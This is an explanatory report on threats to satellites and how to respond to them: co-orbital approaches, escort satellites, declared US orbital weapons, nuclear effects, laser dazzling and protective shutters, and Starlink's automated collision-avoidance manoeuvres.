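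An evasive manoeuvre works better when it is made much earlier. If a satellite in low orbit changes its speed by 1 m/s along its direction of flight, it will be about 17 km from its expected position after one orbit. In geostationary orbit, the same change moves a satellite about 10 km from its expected position in three hours. The attacker can allow for this only by tracking the satellite again and sending the weapon a correction. Small, irregular manoeuvres made before any launch exploit this need for new tracking data and require no decision under pressure.

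Manoeuvring satellites need fuel. At the CSIS event, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said that one Chinese burn in geostationary orbit used about six years' worth. An opponent could make a satellite waste fuel by launching rockets that only look like a threat. Refuelling would ease the problem, and China may have been the first to do it. Two of its satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, docked and undocked in the second half of 2025, and *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that they probably transferred fuel.

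### Satellites that come close and wait

A weapon already in orbit gives no launch warning when it attacks. According to the US Space Force, Russia has deployed probable prototypes of such weapons in five years since 2017. It put the last four into orbits matching those of US national security satellites. One prototype ejected an object near a Russian satellite during a weapon test. In 2025, three other Russian satellites practised approaches to within 1 km, and an object they released then made its own close approaches.

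China also practises close manoeuvres in orbit. Kari Bingen of CSIS described five Chinese satellites that moved together in low orbit less than a kilometre apart, two of them perhaps within metres of each other. She said the satellites steer themselves at such distances. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) reports that in 2023 the Chinese satellite TJS-3 came within 10 km of foreign spacecraft in geostationary orbit several times. Samson and Brett record that US surveillance satellites have also closely approached three newer satellites in the same Chinese series.

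Such a threat can develop slowly, as it did with the four Russian satellites near the radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with data. Russia launched them in April 2026 with one part of their orbit already matched to that of the radar satellite. Around 20 May they changed the tilt of their orbits to match its orbital plane. The radar satellite's operator had about a month to notice, and nothing had happened to the satellite. Clayton Swope of CSIS found it hard to see the move as anything but a threat, but he also wondered whether the four were radar satellites themselves, there to test whether one radar could interfere with another.

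If one of them did attack, the last step could be very short. A satellite closing at 20 m/s from a kilometre away hits its target in 50 seconds, and a jammer does not have to move closer. The defender therefore has weeks with nothing clear to react to, then less than a minute to respond to an attack. A faster computer helps only in that minute. Swope, who used to work with the CIA, said of the weeks before it: "You never know intentions. You're always guessing, essentially."

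Past behaviour helps a little in judging a satellite's intent. Madeleine Chang, a former visiting fellow at CSIS, reviewed ten years of Chinese satellite movements in geostationary orbit and found that 85 per cent of the satellites stayed put. Some of the others parked beside one satellite after another, and some drifted steadily along the belt. But an eavesdropper parks next to a satellite just as an attacker would, and American satellites move in similar ways. The public record is also lopsided. Samson complained that US tracking companies are eager to publish what Russia and China do in orbit but say little about the United States, which makes it hard to judge how unusual these movements are.

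The standard public format for tracking data describes an orbit in two lines of numbers and leaves out manoeuvres. Swope compared using it to tracking an airliner by its departure time and general direction. With more than 15,000 active satellites in orbit, a defender who relies on this format may discover an approach days late, a delay that better tracking would prevent.

No approach on the public record has ended in one country's satellite physically attacking another's, so a rule to destroy any satellite that came too close would have been wrong every time. Moving away would have used only some fuel, but it is a weak defence against an opponent who follows. The pursuer needs about the same change in velocity as the defender to keep up, so the outcome depends on which satellite has more fuel.

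People have time to handle most of this themselves. They can photograph the approaching satellite, ask its owner what it is doing, publish its orbit and plan a manoeuvre. Only the last minute calls for advance authorisation. Operators might authorise their satellite to thrust away and protect its sensors if an object within a kilometre starts to close faster than a set speed. Authorising it to shoot under the same conditions would be a much larger step.

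### Escorts and American weapons in orbit

Some governments want to station a second satellite nearby to deal with the intruder. Samson and Brett count four countries with plans for, or an interest in, such escort or "bodyguard" satellites: France, Germany, India and Japan. At the CSIS event, Samson said she was not clear what the term meant in practice. France has the most concrete project, TOUTATIS, which Breaking Defense (2025) describes as two very small satellites due for launch in 2026. One is a spotter, and the other, SPLINTER, should be able to approach a threatening satellite by itself and take unspecified action against it.

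An escort satellite must be in position before an attack begins. One that waits 10 km away and flies at 50 m/s takes 200 seconds to arrive, far too late to stop an attacker that reaches its target in 50 seconds. The escort must therefore stay very close or carry something that works at a distance, such as a jammer. Either way, it looks to other countries like the satellites it guards against. A collision next to the protected satellite would also hit it with debris.

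A defender could also try to intercept the missile on its way up, although no country has publicly demonstrated this in defence of a satellite. There would be more time than in the boost-phase defence of a city. With a first firing solution 45 seconds after launch, an attack like the Russian test would leave about 280 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight, compared with 130 for a solid-fuel ICBM. Thirty seconds of human judgement would take up about a tenth of the available time, rather than nearly a quarter. However, after the missile's engines stop, the interceptor has to find a small target without a plume. There is also still a risk of hitting a peaceful launch.

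Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, reports that on 14 September 2026 the US Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, told a conference near Washington that the country "now has on-orbit space control weapons". He said they could defend US forces against hostile action but would not say what they were. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, adds that he gave no number or launch date and refused to say whether anyone had tested them. He argued that details would undermine the deterrent. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but permits other weapons.

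Samson guessed that he meant jammers, which create no debris. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst interviewed in Kommersant's *Объявление космического масштаба*, thought he might have meant an inspection satellite with a greater ability to act against other spacecraft. The risks are quite different, because a jammer may do no permanent damage, whereas a satellite that can grab or ram another may permanently disable it.

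According to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit* (2026), a Space Force spokesperson said the weapons can be used offensively and defensively at the direction of the regional and specialist military commands. This is the only public hint about who decides, and it leaves open whether a commander must approve each use or may approve a rule in advance. "Defending the joint force" is also a broad purpose. Bingen says that no commander lets enemy aircraft fly over their troops unchallenged, and that people increasingly see satellites used for targeting in the same way. On that reading, the purpose might include attacking a satellite that threatens no other satellite.

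Russia and China objected the next day. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that the announcement ignored the possible consequences of a conflict and threatened long-term stability in space, according to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry spokesman urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space, according to Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons 'exposes space hegemony'* (2026). A reporter had also asked whether China had deployed such weapons, but the spokesman's quoted reply does not address that.

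Defense Daily's *CSIS Suggests Deterrence Value of Disclosing More U.S. Counterspace Systems* (2025) reports that CSIS had recommended in 2025 that the United States reveal some of its anti-satellite weapons to aid deterrence. Samson fears the statement will backfire, because China and Russia can now cite it to justify their own programmes and the United States depends on satellites more than any other country. The statement is also vague, so a Chinese officer who watches an American satellite approach now knows that some American satellites are weapons but cannot tell which.

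### Attacks on many satellites

Missiles are poorly suited to disabling many satellites at once. Satellites in low orbit come within range of a launch site a few at a time, so a missile campaign from one country would take hours, and the first losses would warn the operators of the rest. To hit a geostationary satellite at the same moment as one in low orbit, the attacker would have to launch the missile at the geostationary satellite about four hours earlier. If the attacker already had satellites in position near their targets, all of them could act in the same second. Moving many of them into place would be conspicuous, but, as the Russian example shows, observers might not be able to tell what the movements were for.

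An attacker may be able to disable satellites without touching them. In January 2026 the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the US Air & Space Forces Association, gathered more than 50 experts to work through crises in orbit. RTVI's *Война в космосе* ("War in space") summarises the outcome. In one scenario, a cyberattack on ground systems cut power in several American states and disrupted US Space Command. Such an attack costs far less than destroying satellites and can put entire constellations out of use. The participants also concluded that attacks by Russia, China and Iran in different places, even if uncoordinated, could leave the United States to choose between doing nothing and an escalation it could not control. These conclusions are informed opinion based on invented scenarios, so they are little guide to how likely such attacks are. But several crises at once could plausibly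 require more attention than the people in charge can give, even if each crisis alone would leave them plenty of time.

Spreading a task over many satellites reduces what any one attack can achieve. The United States is doing this with missile warning. Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026) reports a $3.5 billion order for 72 low-orbit tracking satellites, which will supplement the large warning satellites and launch from 2029. Each tracking satellite costs just under $50 million. An attacker using one missile per satellite would need dozens of missiles to open a lasting gap, and the defenders would not have to decide anything in the first few minutes. This protection takes years to build and does little against a cyberattack on the ground stations that all the satellites share.

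Replacing a satellite takes longer than any of the attacks, but it can be quick by the standards of spaceflight. In Victus Nox, a US exercise in 2023, a company launched a satellite 27 hours after it received the order, with the satellite and rocket ready in advance. Without such a reserve, replacing a large satellite means building one, which usually takes years.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

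Having many satellites offers less protection against a nuclear weapon like the one US intelligence says Russia is developing. In its 2026 report on threats in space, the DIA judges that a nuclear explosion could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. The effects could reach most orbits, depending on the attack's design (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, was more cautious in April 2026, referring to reports that Russia was "potentially thinking about" putting such a weapon in orbit.

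Space has no air to carry the blast of a nuclear explosion, so the first damage comes from X-rays, which reach a satellite 1,000 km away in about three thousandths of a second. Neither a person nor a computer can do anything useful in that time. The Earth's magnetic field also traps electrons from the explosion, which wear out satellites' electronics over weeks or months. At least six satellites failed in this way after Starfish Prime, a US nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific in 1962. Operators today would have time to discuss this slower damage, but few satellites carry enough fuel to climb out of the radiation.

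Effective measures have to be taken before an attack. ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns* describes a recommendation to use large numbers of satellites in varied orbits, harden them against radiation and prepare to replace them quickly. Variety matters more than number here, since a thousand satellites at one altitude would all pass through the same radiation, and any replacements would have to survive it too.

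The defender could also destroy the weapon before it explodes. The weapon might orbit the Earth for months, which would give political leaders time to decide, but they would still have to act on a guess about what was inside and whether anyone meant to use it. Its owner would deny that it carried a warhead, and outsiders could hardly prove that it did. Destroying it in peacetime would make the defender the first to attack, and the builders might have designed the warhead to explode when something hits it.

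### Why an attack on warning satellites is different

Without its infrared warning satellites, the United States would lose roughly half of its warning time, because ground radars detect an ICBM only once it rises above their horizon. A country planning a nuclear first strike would therefore have good reason to blind these satellites first. If several fail together, an officer has to consider that missiles may already be in the air.

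The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect the shorter-range missiles that would carry conventional warheads in a regional war. China might attack these satellites to help such missiles reach an airbase or an aircraft carrier, even if it had no plans to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton calls this overlap entanglement. An attack with a limited purpose damages a system on which nuclear forces depend, and the victim cannot tell what the purpose is. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

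An agreement to leave certain satellites alone might help, but Swope doubted that the Pentagon would ever accept one, because an opponent could also infer from a list of forbidden targets which satellites it may attack. He thought it dangerous to assume that everyone already treats nuclear-related satellites as a separate category. Countries have tried one kind of interference after another in recent wars and faced few consequences each time. The Mitchell Institute's experts noted that the United States has not published a full list of what it would treat as an act of war in space, which gives its opponents room to experiment and slows its own commanders.

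A computer that treated the loss of warning satellites as evidence of a nuclear attack would rate an attack most likely when it had the least information. A solar storm, a software fault or a laser that dazzled a few sensors could cause the same outages. The safer automatic response is to point other sensors at known missile fields and check whether the failures have a common cause. A computer can start both immediately, and neither harms anyone. The 72 low-orbit satellites should also help, if they arrive on schedule. With dozens still working, the officer on duty can check the missile fields for launches, which is nearly impossible after three out of four warning satellites fail.

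## Lasers aimed at satellites

A missile takes minutes to reach a satellite in low orbit, but a laser beam covers 500 km in less than two thousandths of a second and reaches geostationary orbit in about an eighth of a second. No warning that the laser has fired can reach the satellite before the beam does, so the first sign of the attack is the light. A defence must either be in place beforehand or start after the light arrives.

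Operators have some general warning. They can find many laser sites in satellite pictures and predict when a satellite will pass over them. An attacker may also first use a weak laser to measure the satellite's position. But peaceful stations routinely do this by bouncing laser light off reflectors on navigation and survey satellites, so a faint beam is poor evidence of an attack.

### Dazzling and damage

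Dazzling floods an imaging sensor with light and spoils part of the picture for a while. A stronger beam damages the sensor permanently, and a very strong one can disable the whole satellite. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) gives rough figures for the laser power needed:

| Laser power | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| About 10 watts | Dazzles the sensor and hides an area on the ground |
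| About 40 watts | Permanently damages a few pixels, under some conditions |
| Kilowatts | Does significant damage to the sensor |
| Much higher | Overheats the batteries, temperature control or steering, so the satellite fails |

A ten-watt laser beam carries about as much power as a household LED bulb uses, but the satellite's telescope concentrates the light on a small part of the sensor. Secure World Foundation considers it harder to keep the beam on the satellite than to generate the power.

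The first two rows differ by only a factor of four, and the real threshold depends on optics that the attacker cannot inspect. An attacker who turns up the power to hide a larger area may destroy part of the sensor by accident, so permanent damage does not prove intent to cause it. Dazzling wears off by itself, but some sensors need several readouts to clear the electric charge, so a few more pictures may be lost after the beam has gone.

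Heating also takes time, which gives the defender a chance to respond. Suppose a steady beam needs one second to ruin a sensor. A shutter that closes after a tenth of a millisecond lets in one ten-thousandth of that energy, but a person who takes ten seconds to react is too late. Attackers can shorten the heating time by using deformable mirrors to correct for atmospheric blurring, as Hendrickx explains in *Peresvet*, a study of a Russian laser. They can also use a laser pulse too short for any shutter to close in time.

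Even a steady laser beam from the ground may shine into the telescope of a satellite in low orbit too briefly for anyone to react. A satellite at 500 km passes over the ground at about 7 km per second. If its telescope covers 15 km along the track, the laser stays in view for about two seconds, unless the satellite turns to keep the site in view. A geostationary warning satellite watches the same region all day, so a laser there could shine into its telescope for hours, although the same beam would be about 5,000 times weaker at that distance than at 500 km.

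### What a satellite can do while the light is on

A satellite has to detect a laser before people or automated systems can respond to it. In the mid-1970s the contractor Martin Marietta was developing a detector for the telescopes of US missile-warning satellites. It could have alerted the Air Force, leaving the response to people, or automatically triggered a protective shutter. *U.S. Moves to Upgrade Missile Warning* (Miller, 1974) reported that the Air Force was trying to make these satellites less vulnerable to hostile action. In 1990 the US Naval Research Laboratory launched LACE, a satellite whose three sensor arrays measured laser beams from the ground. Today the manufacturer Jena-Optronik offers a sensor that detects, identifies and tracks lasers by itself, with a field of view of more than 100 degrees and four channels for different wavelengths.

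A shutter can then block the light. SpaceDaily's *Artificial "Eyelids" Protect SpySats From Lasers* (2000) describes "eyelids" for spy satellites, developed by the American company MCNC, that close in a split second. Other engineers have built tiny shutters that close in a tenth of a millisecond when a voltage is applied and spring open when it is removed. If the power fails, a satellite with this kind of shutter can still take pictures but is unprotected.

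*Systems and methods for protecting against high-radiant-flux light based on time-of-flight* (Neville and Tillotson, 2018), a patent assigned to Boeing, proposes closing a shutter before any of the light reaches the image sensor. Light takes ten billionths of a second to travel three metres, so if a detector were at the front of a three-metre optical path and the shutter at the back, the shutter would have that long to close. It would have to be extremely fast, because a shutter that takes a tenth of a millisecond to close would need a path 30 km long. The patent does not show that anyone has flown such a device.

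Filters avoid the delay. A filter that blocks a narrow band of wavelengths can stay in place permanently and needs no decision, but it protects only against lasers that the designers expected. Some materials darken by themselves in intense light and could protect against short pulses. The satellite can also turn away, which limits a long exposure but does little against a short one because turning is slow. At one degree per second, moving the laser from the centre of a two-degree field of view to its edge takes one second.

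All of these responses must happen too quickly for operators on the ground to decide on them, even when a ground station is in view. They therefore have to be automatic, and people can influence them only by choosing the equipment and the rules in advance.

### How an opponent can misuse the shutter

Closing the shutter protects the sensor, but the satellite still loses the picture. If the attacker only wanted to hide something on the ground, that is enough. Triggering the shutter may also take less light than dazzling the sensor, so the attacker could use a cheaper laser and claim to have been measuring the satellite's orbit.

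Britain is developing a sensor to detect lasers aimed at satellites. A defence source told Rozouvan, in *UK's sensors will distinguish between 'benign and hostile lasers' targeting satellites*, that it will detect any laser light above a certain threshold, from the ground or from space, and that such light may be intended only for tracking. According to SatNews' *Critical UK satellites to be defended from laser threats* (2025), the sensor will determine the laser's characteristics and whether it threatens the satellite, then inform the military. Army Recognition's *UK Space Command funds sensor project to counter satellite dazzling lasers* puts the cost at about £500,000. The published descriptions do not give the threshold, and they describe the sensor as informing people rather than closing a shutter itself.

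Electro Optics' *Laser warning system from Sentinel gives crews up to 30s notice* describes a detector for military vehicles that filters out civilian lasers to avoid false alarms. A similar filter on a satellite would prevent many unnecessary closures, but an attacker could try to make a weapon resemble a ranging station. A laser's power is a more reliable criterion than its apparent purpose, because a powerful enough laser can overheat a sensor regardless of who owns it.

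The rule for reopening the shutter matters as much as the trigger for closing it, but designers have published very little about it. The figures in the following example are invented. The shutter takes a tenth of a millisecond to close, and the satellite watches an area for five minutes.

| The shutter stays closed for | Viewing time lost to ten brief flashes per second | Total exposure to a steady beam |
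|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | All of it | 0.003 seconds |
| 0.01 seconds | About 10 per cent | 3 seconds |

Under the cautious rule, an opponent needs only one flash every ten seconds, or thirty in all, to keep the satellite blind for the full five minutes. The short closure makes this much harder but exposes the sensor to a real attack for a thousand times as long. That exposure totals three seconds, spread over 30,000 brief openings, so some of the heat can escape in between, but a laser that fires powerful pulses could do its damage during a single opening.

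A better shutter would cover only part of the image. Many telescopes have an internal plane where the image comes into focus before it reaches the sensor, and each spot on that plane corresponds to a spot on the ground. An array of small shutters there could block the area around the laser and leave the rest visible. An opponent would then need many lasers in different places to blind the satellite completely.

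The right threshold for closing a shutter also depends on what the satellite is for. The earlier threshold of 1 per cent assumed that a false alarm causes one unit of harm and a justified closure prevents 99. If a warning satellite is the only one watching a missile field during a crisis, a false alarm might cause 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50 ÷ 149, or about 34 per cent. However, a real attack might permanently blind the satellite if its shutter stays open. Commanders can weigh these risks in advance and choose different rules for peace and crisis. They can also give warning satellites different thresholds so that one flash does not close several shutters at once.

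### Four cases and their uncertainties

In an incident usually dated to 1975, several unexplained "illuminations" affected a US missile-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean. Early accounts attributed them to a laser, but The Space Review reports that the Pentagon later backed away from this and concluded that massive gas fires might have been responsible. An automatic shutter could easily have closed in response to a fire rather than an attack. The incident still led engineers to make later sensors less vulnerable to Soviet lasers.

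A test in October 1997 is much better established. The United States fired MIRACL, an infrared laser capable of several megawatts, at MSTI-3, an American satellite that carried infrared sensors and had finished its mission. The Pentagon said that the test was defensive and would improve the computer models used to protect US satellites, but it did not publish detailed results. Secure World Foundation concludes that MIRACL appeared to have demonstrated an ability to damage satellites, which is a weaker claim than saying that it damaged MSTI-3.

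The evidence about China is weaker. Press reports in 2006 claimed that China had fired lasers at American reconnaissance satellites, but Hendrickx writes only that China may have tested dazzling on US satellites in the mid-2000s. A laser-ranging station is another possible explanation. Its laser is strong enough to dazzle a sensor, but it fires in pulses and can affect a satellite's telescope only if the telescope points at the station during a pulse. Without data from the satellites, outsiders cannot tell whether a laser was meant to blind a satellite or to measure its orbit.

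Russia has acknowledged that it has a laser called Peresvet but has not disclosed its technical details, and its type and power remain unknown. The laser travels on a truck and is based with mobile intercontinental missiles. Russia's defence minister said that five missile divisions had it in operation from 1 December 2019, and the chief of the general staff said that its task is to conceal the missiles' movements. In 2018 the defence ministry wrote on Facebook that Peresvet could "fight satellites in orbit", then removed the statement within an hour. Hendrickx found stronger evidence of this purpose in Russian court records, where a related contract describes a mobile system to suppress optical reconnaissance satellites. The documents also mention a link to Russia's space surveillance headquarters, which would tell the crews where the satellites are.

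Recent assessments agree that anti-satellite laser weapons exist. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2025 assessment that China has fielded directed-energy weapons, a category that includes lasers. The US Space Force wrote in July 2026 that China might have lasers able to damage satellite structures as well as sensors by the mid-to-late 2020s, and that Russia may deploy more powerful lasers by 2030. Secure World Foundation reported in 2026 that France and Germany are interested in lasers as non-destructive anti-satellite weapons. In its 2025 report, it found no technical obstacle to an American anti-satellite laser weapon, but no sign of an operational one. The US Air Force dropped its mobile dazzler in 2004.

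Evidence of use is much harder to find. CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) reports no public indication that any country had tested or used a laser dazzler in the preceding year. This is weak evidence that no dazzling occurred, because dazzling leaves no debris and the owner of a dazzled satellite may prefer not to disclose it.

### What people can decide afterwards

Once the satellite has protected itself, or failed to, people have hours or days to respond, and they first have to find the source. A laser that hides something on the ground must be close to it, and the position of the bright spot in the picture shows roughly where the beam came from. A laser on an aircraft is harder to find, because the aircraft may have landed hundreds of kilometres away by the time anyone looks for it. In August 2009 a Russian A-60 aircraft fired a laser at Ajisai, a Japanese survey satellite covered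 in reflectors, to test its aim.

Engineers can compare new pictures with old ones to see whether a laser has permanently damaged a satellite's sensor. The attacker often cannot tell whether the laser worked, and a public complaint about a ruined sensor would help the attacker find out. A government might instead protest privately, publish the laser's location without describing its effect, or say nothing and send another satellite. Radar satellites are a good choice because a dazzling laser does not affect them.

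The purpose of a laser attack may be the hardest thing to determine. Russia could use its Peresvet laser to hide its missiles because it feared an attack or because it was preparing one, and the beam would look the same in both cases. Analysts need other evidence, such as radar images and intercepted communications, to tell which is more likely.

Striking back needs the most thought because Peresvet's home bases are also nuclear missile bases, so an attack on the laser could look like the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces. The decision does not have to be quick just because the laser beam travels at the speed of light. Destroying the laser's truck an hour later would not recover the lost pictures, but it might prevent further dazzling, which a commander may consider worthwhile in a war.

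### Lasers as defensive weapons

A satellite could also carry a laser for its own defence. The Aerospace Corporation's *Defensive Dazzling/Blinding* (2023) proposes using one to blind the guidance system of an approaching weapon, much as aircraft use lasers against heat-seeking missiles. This could make dodging far more effective, because a blinded weapon cannot correct its course to follow the satellite. If the laser only dazzles the weapon's sensor, it has to keep shining until too little time remains for a correction. The satellite also needs time to find the weapon and aim at it, so in most cases it would have to start the laser defence automatically. Firing by mistake might damage a harmless satellite's camera, which is serious but far less so than a collision.

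The United States put a megawatt-class laser in a Boeing 747 to destroy missiles during the boost phase, tested it against several targets and cancelled the project in 2011. A laser beam reaches its target almost at once but then has to heat it. As Gopalaswamy and Dant point out, a laser engages one target at a time and must stay on it for seconds before switching to another. They give the example of FIREFLY, an American anti-drone laser of 5 to 40 kilowatts, whose specification lists what it can detect, track and defeat but not what it should engage first.

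Suppose an orbiting laser needs three seconds to destroy a missile and two to aim at the next one. Against solid-fuel missiles launched together, it has the same 130 seconds as an interceptor, from 45 to 175 seconds after launch, so it can destroy 26. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), a background paper for the US Congress, counted about 1,400 Soviet intercontinental missiles. Under these assumptions, stopping all of them would take 54 lasers within range at the same moment, and many more in orbit. The attacker could also add heat shielding, so that each missile took longer to destroy. Carter describes a missile design with one gram of shielding on every square centimetre of its body. If that raised the heating time from three seconds to eight, each laser could destroy only 13 missiles.

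A person could approve each target without slowing the laser down if they judged the next missile while the beam was still on the current one. They would have about five seconds per missile, enough to catch an obvious error but not to plan the sequence. If the laser waited five seconds for approval before each shot, it would again destroy only 13 missiles.

The order of targets can matter as much as speed. Suppose the attacker launches 25 solid-fuel missiles that burn for three minutes and 25 liquid-fuel missiles that burn for five. A laser that targets the solid-fuel missiles first finishes with them 170 seconds after launch and with the liquid-fuel missiles at 295 seconds, just in time to stop all 50. If it starts with the liquid-fuel missiles, it has time for only one solid-fuel missile and stops 26 in total.

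At 45 seconds, however, the defence may not yet be able to tell the two types apart. More than two-thirds of the Soviet missiles in Carter's count carried several warheads, so a defence without enough lasers might prefer to destroy those first, even if it stopped fewer missiles. People can choose between these priorities before an attack, but the laser needs a new target every five seconds, so a computer would have to revise the order as each missile's type became clear.

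## Starlink's automatic collision avoidance

Computers steer the thousands of satellites in Starlink, the internet constellation of the American company SpaceX, away from debris and other spacecraft without a person approving each manoeuvre. SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses the satellites, that they made 207,152 such manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. No other satellites are known to have made so many protective responses without human approval, although the Starlink satellites were not under attack.

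### From a tracking message to a manoeuvre

Hejduk, Miller and colleagues describe the procedure in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023). Several of them work for SpaceX and others for NASA.

1. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares the satellite's planned path with the paths of all the objects in its catalogue.
2. The squadron sends a message about each object that will come near. The message gives both objects' expected positions at the closest approach and the likely error in each. SpaceX asks for messages about a large volume of space, so the satellite also knows about objects that would matter only if it moved.
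3. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its own path for the next 48 hours and the probability of a collision with each object.
4. If a probability is above the threshold, the software tries other paths until it finds one that is safe from all the listed objects.
5. The satellite sends the new plan to the ground, and SpaceX shares it with other operators. The thrusters usually fire within about five hours of the plan becoming final.

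Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while most operators use a threshold of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also applies criteria based on distance, which its filing does not specify. People chose all these numbers beforehand, so they authorised each manoeuvre in advance. In principle, a person could still cancel a manoeuvre in the hours before the thrusters fire.

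A simplified formula shows what the threshold means in practice. If the predicted positions have the same typical error σ in every direction, the probability of a collision is roughly

P = (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where d is the predicted distance at the closest approach and R is the two objects' combined radius, here 10 m. A satellite would then move if it expected to pass within these distances:

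| Typical error | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 450 m | 820 m |
| 2,000 m | Never moves | 5.5 km |

For a well-tracked object, making the threshold more than 300 times stricter less than doubles the distance at which the satellite moves. If an object is badly tracked, the error is so large that the calculated probability stays below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 even when the prediction is a direct hit, so the satellite doesn't move. The strict threshold avoids this, but the satellite then moves for many objects that would have missed it by kilometres. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, called this "dodging ghosts" in an interview for *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026).

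### Whether people would be too slow

SpaceX has since added its own tracking. SpaceX's *Stargaze* (2026) describes a system that uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, small cameras that measure which way a satellite is pointing, to spot passing objects and deliver warnings within minutes. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another company's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, which cut the expected distance to about 60 m. The Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour of the change being detected.

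The case is much stronger evidence for tracking objects quickly than for removing human approval. SpaceX writes that the response might have failed if it had needed that approval. This is true of the traditional routine, in which operators exchange calls and emails and, according to NASA, may need several days to plan and carry out a manoeuvre. But four of the five hours were left over, and someone on duty could have approved the plan in a few minutes.

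The number of manoeuvres is a better argument for automation, though not a decisive one. The satellites made about 1,140 a day. If a person took five minutes to check each one, the checks would take 95 hours a day, enough to keep four people busy around the clock. SpaceX could easily afford them, but keeping them attentive would be harder, because nearly every manoeuvre they approved would be to avoid an object that would have missed anyway.

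The workload has grown since the previous half-year, when the total was 148,696, according to de Selding in *SpaceX*. Part of the rise comes from new satellites. Threshold changes also make totals hard to compare, as de Selding pointed out when SpaceX lowered its threshold in an earlier period.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that the small risks left after each manoeuvre add up. He puts each one at about one in a million, and expects the constellation to have made a million manoeuvres by as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over that many manoeuvres is 63 per cent. Lewis's one-in-a-million figure is probably too high, since a satellite that manoeuvres when its collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million should end up with a risk below that. But even a remaining risk of 3 in 10 million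 per manoeuvre would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision.

### Failures and near-conflicts

SpaceX lists 22 cases in the half-year in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. The data about the other object were late, inconsistent or wrong in 19 cases, and the website that distributes the warnings was down in the other three. SpaceX attributes none of the cases to the onboard software, but it is reporting on itself, and few operators publish figures to compare.

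The best-known early conflict involved a breakdown in communication between people. On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of about 320 km. The two operators had exchanged emails days earlier, when the collision risk was low and SpaceX saw no need to move. The risk then rose to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the agency's threshold. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept the operator on duty from seeing the later messages.

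In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its crewed space station had to avoid Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October that year. It said that on the second occasion the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and Chinese controllers could not tell where it would go. The United States replied that it had found no significant probability of a collision. Both statements may be true, because a satellite whose planned path is safe can look dangerous to controllers who do not know the plan, and those with astronauts to protect will reasonably assume the worst.

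The positions were reversed on 12 December 2025, when a satellite from a Chinese launch passed about 200 m from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km. It was one of nine satellites that a Kinetica 1 rocket had launched two days earlier. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* reports that Michael Nicolls, who heads Starlink engineering, said that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. The launch company, CAS Space, denied responsibility. Heise online's *Dangerously Close* reports that the company had followed the required procedure and that the satellite's operator was in charge by then. Newswav's *Starlink satellites almost smash into Chinese ones, SpaceX says* quotes the company as saying the incident occurred nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket.

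Outsiders are not sure which satellite it was. Jonathan's Space Report, a newsletter by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, suggests it may have been one belonging to the United Arab Emirates. The 200 m figure comes from SpaceX, but the underlying problem is well understood. Checks made for a launch end before the Space Force has catalogued the new satellites, and the gap lasts from a day to several weeks. SpaceX attributes five of its 22 failures to this gap, including three from the Kinetica 1 launch, because its satellites had no path data for the objects they needed to avoid.

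### Two satellites that both move

Better data about where an object is now would not solve the problem if that object is also about to move by itself. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 m above satellite B. A's computer raises A's path by 500 m, which would leave it 600 m above B. B's computer has to avoid debris below, so it raises B's path by 600 m, which would leave it 500 m above A. Each move is safe if the other satellite stays on course, but together they put both satellites at the same height.

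There is no well-documented case of two satellites colliding because both manoeuvred to avoid each other. Hejduk and colleagues say that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between an American Iridium satellite and a Russian one, but that is a poor example because the Russian satellite was defunct and could not have manoeuvred. The geometry is still simple enough that operators should guard against such a collision before one happens.

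Operators need to share their satellites' planned movements and have a rule for which satellite moves. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* notes the lack of broadly agreed rules. Operators therefore make their own arrangements. SpaceX moves its satellites to avoid NASA's, and in return NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. When another operator's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, that operator is usually responsible for moving early on. Starlink takes over responsibility as the encounter approaches, with enough time left to act if the other satellite has not moved.

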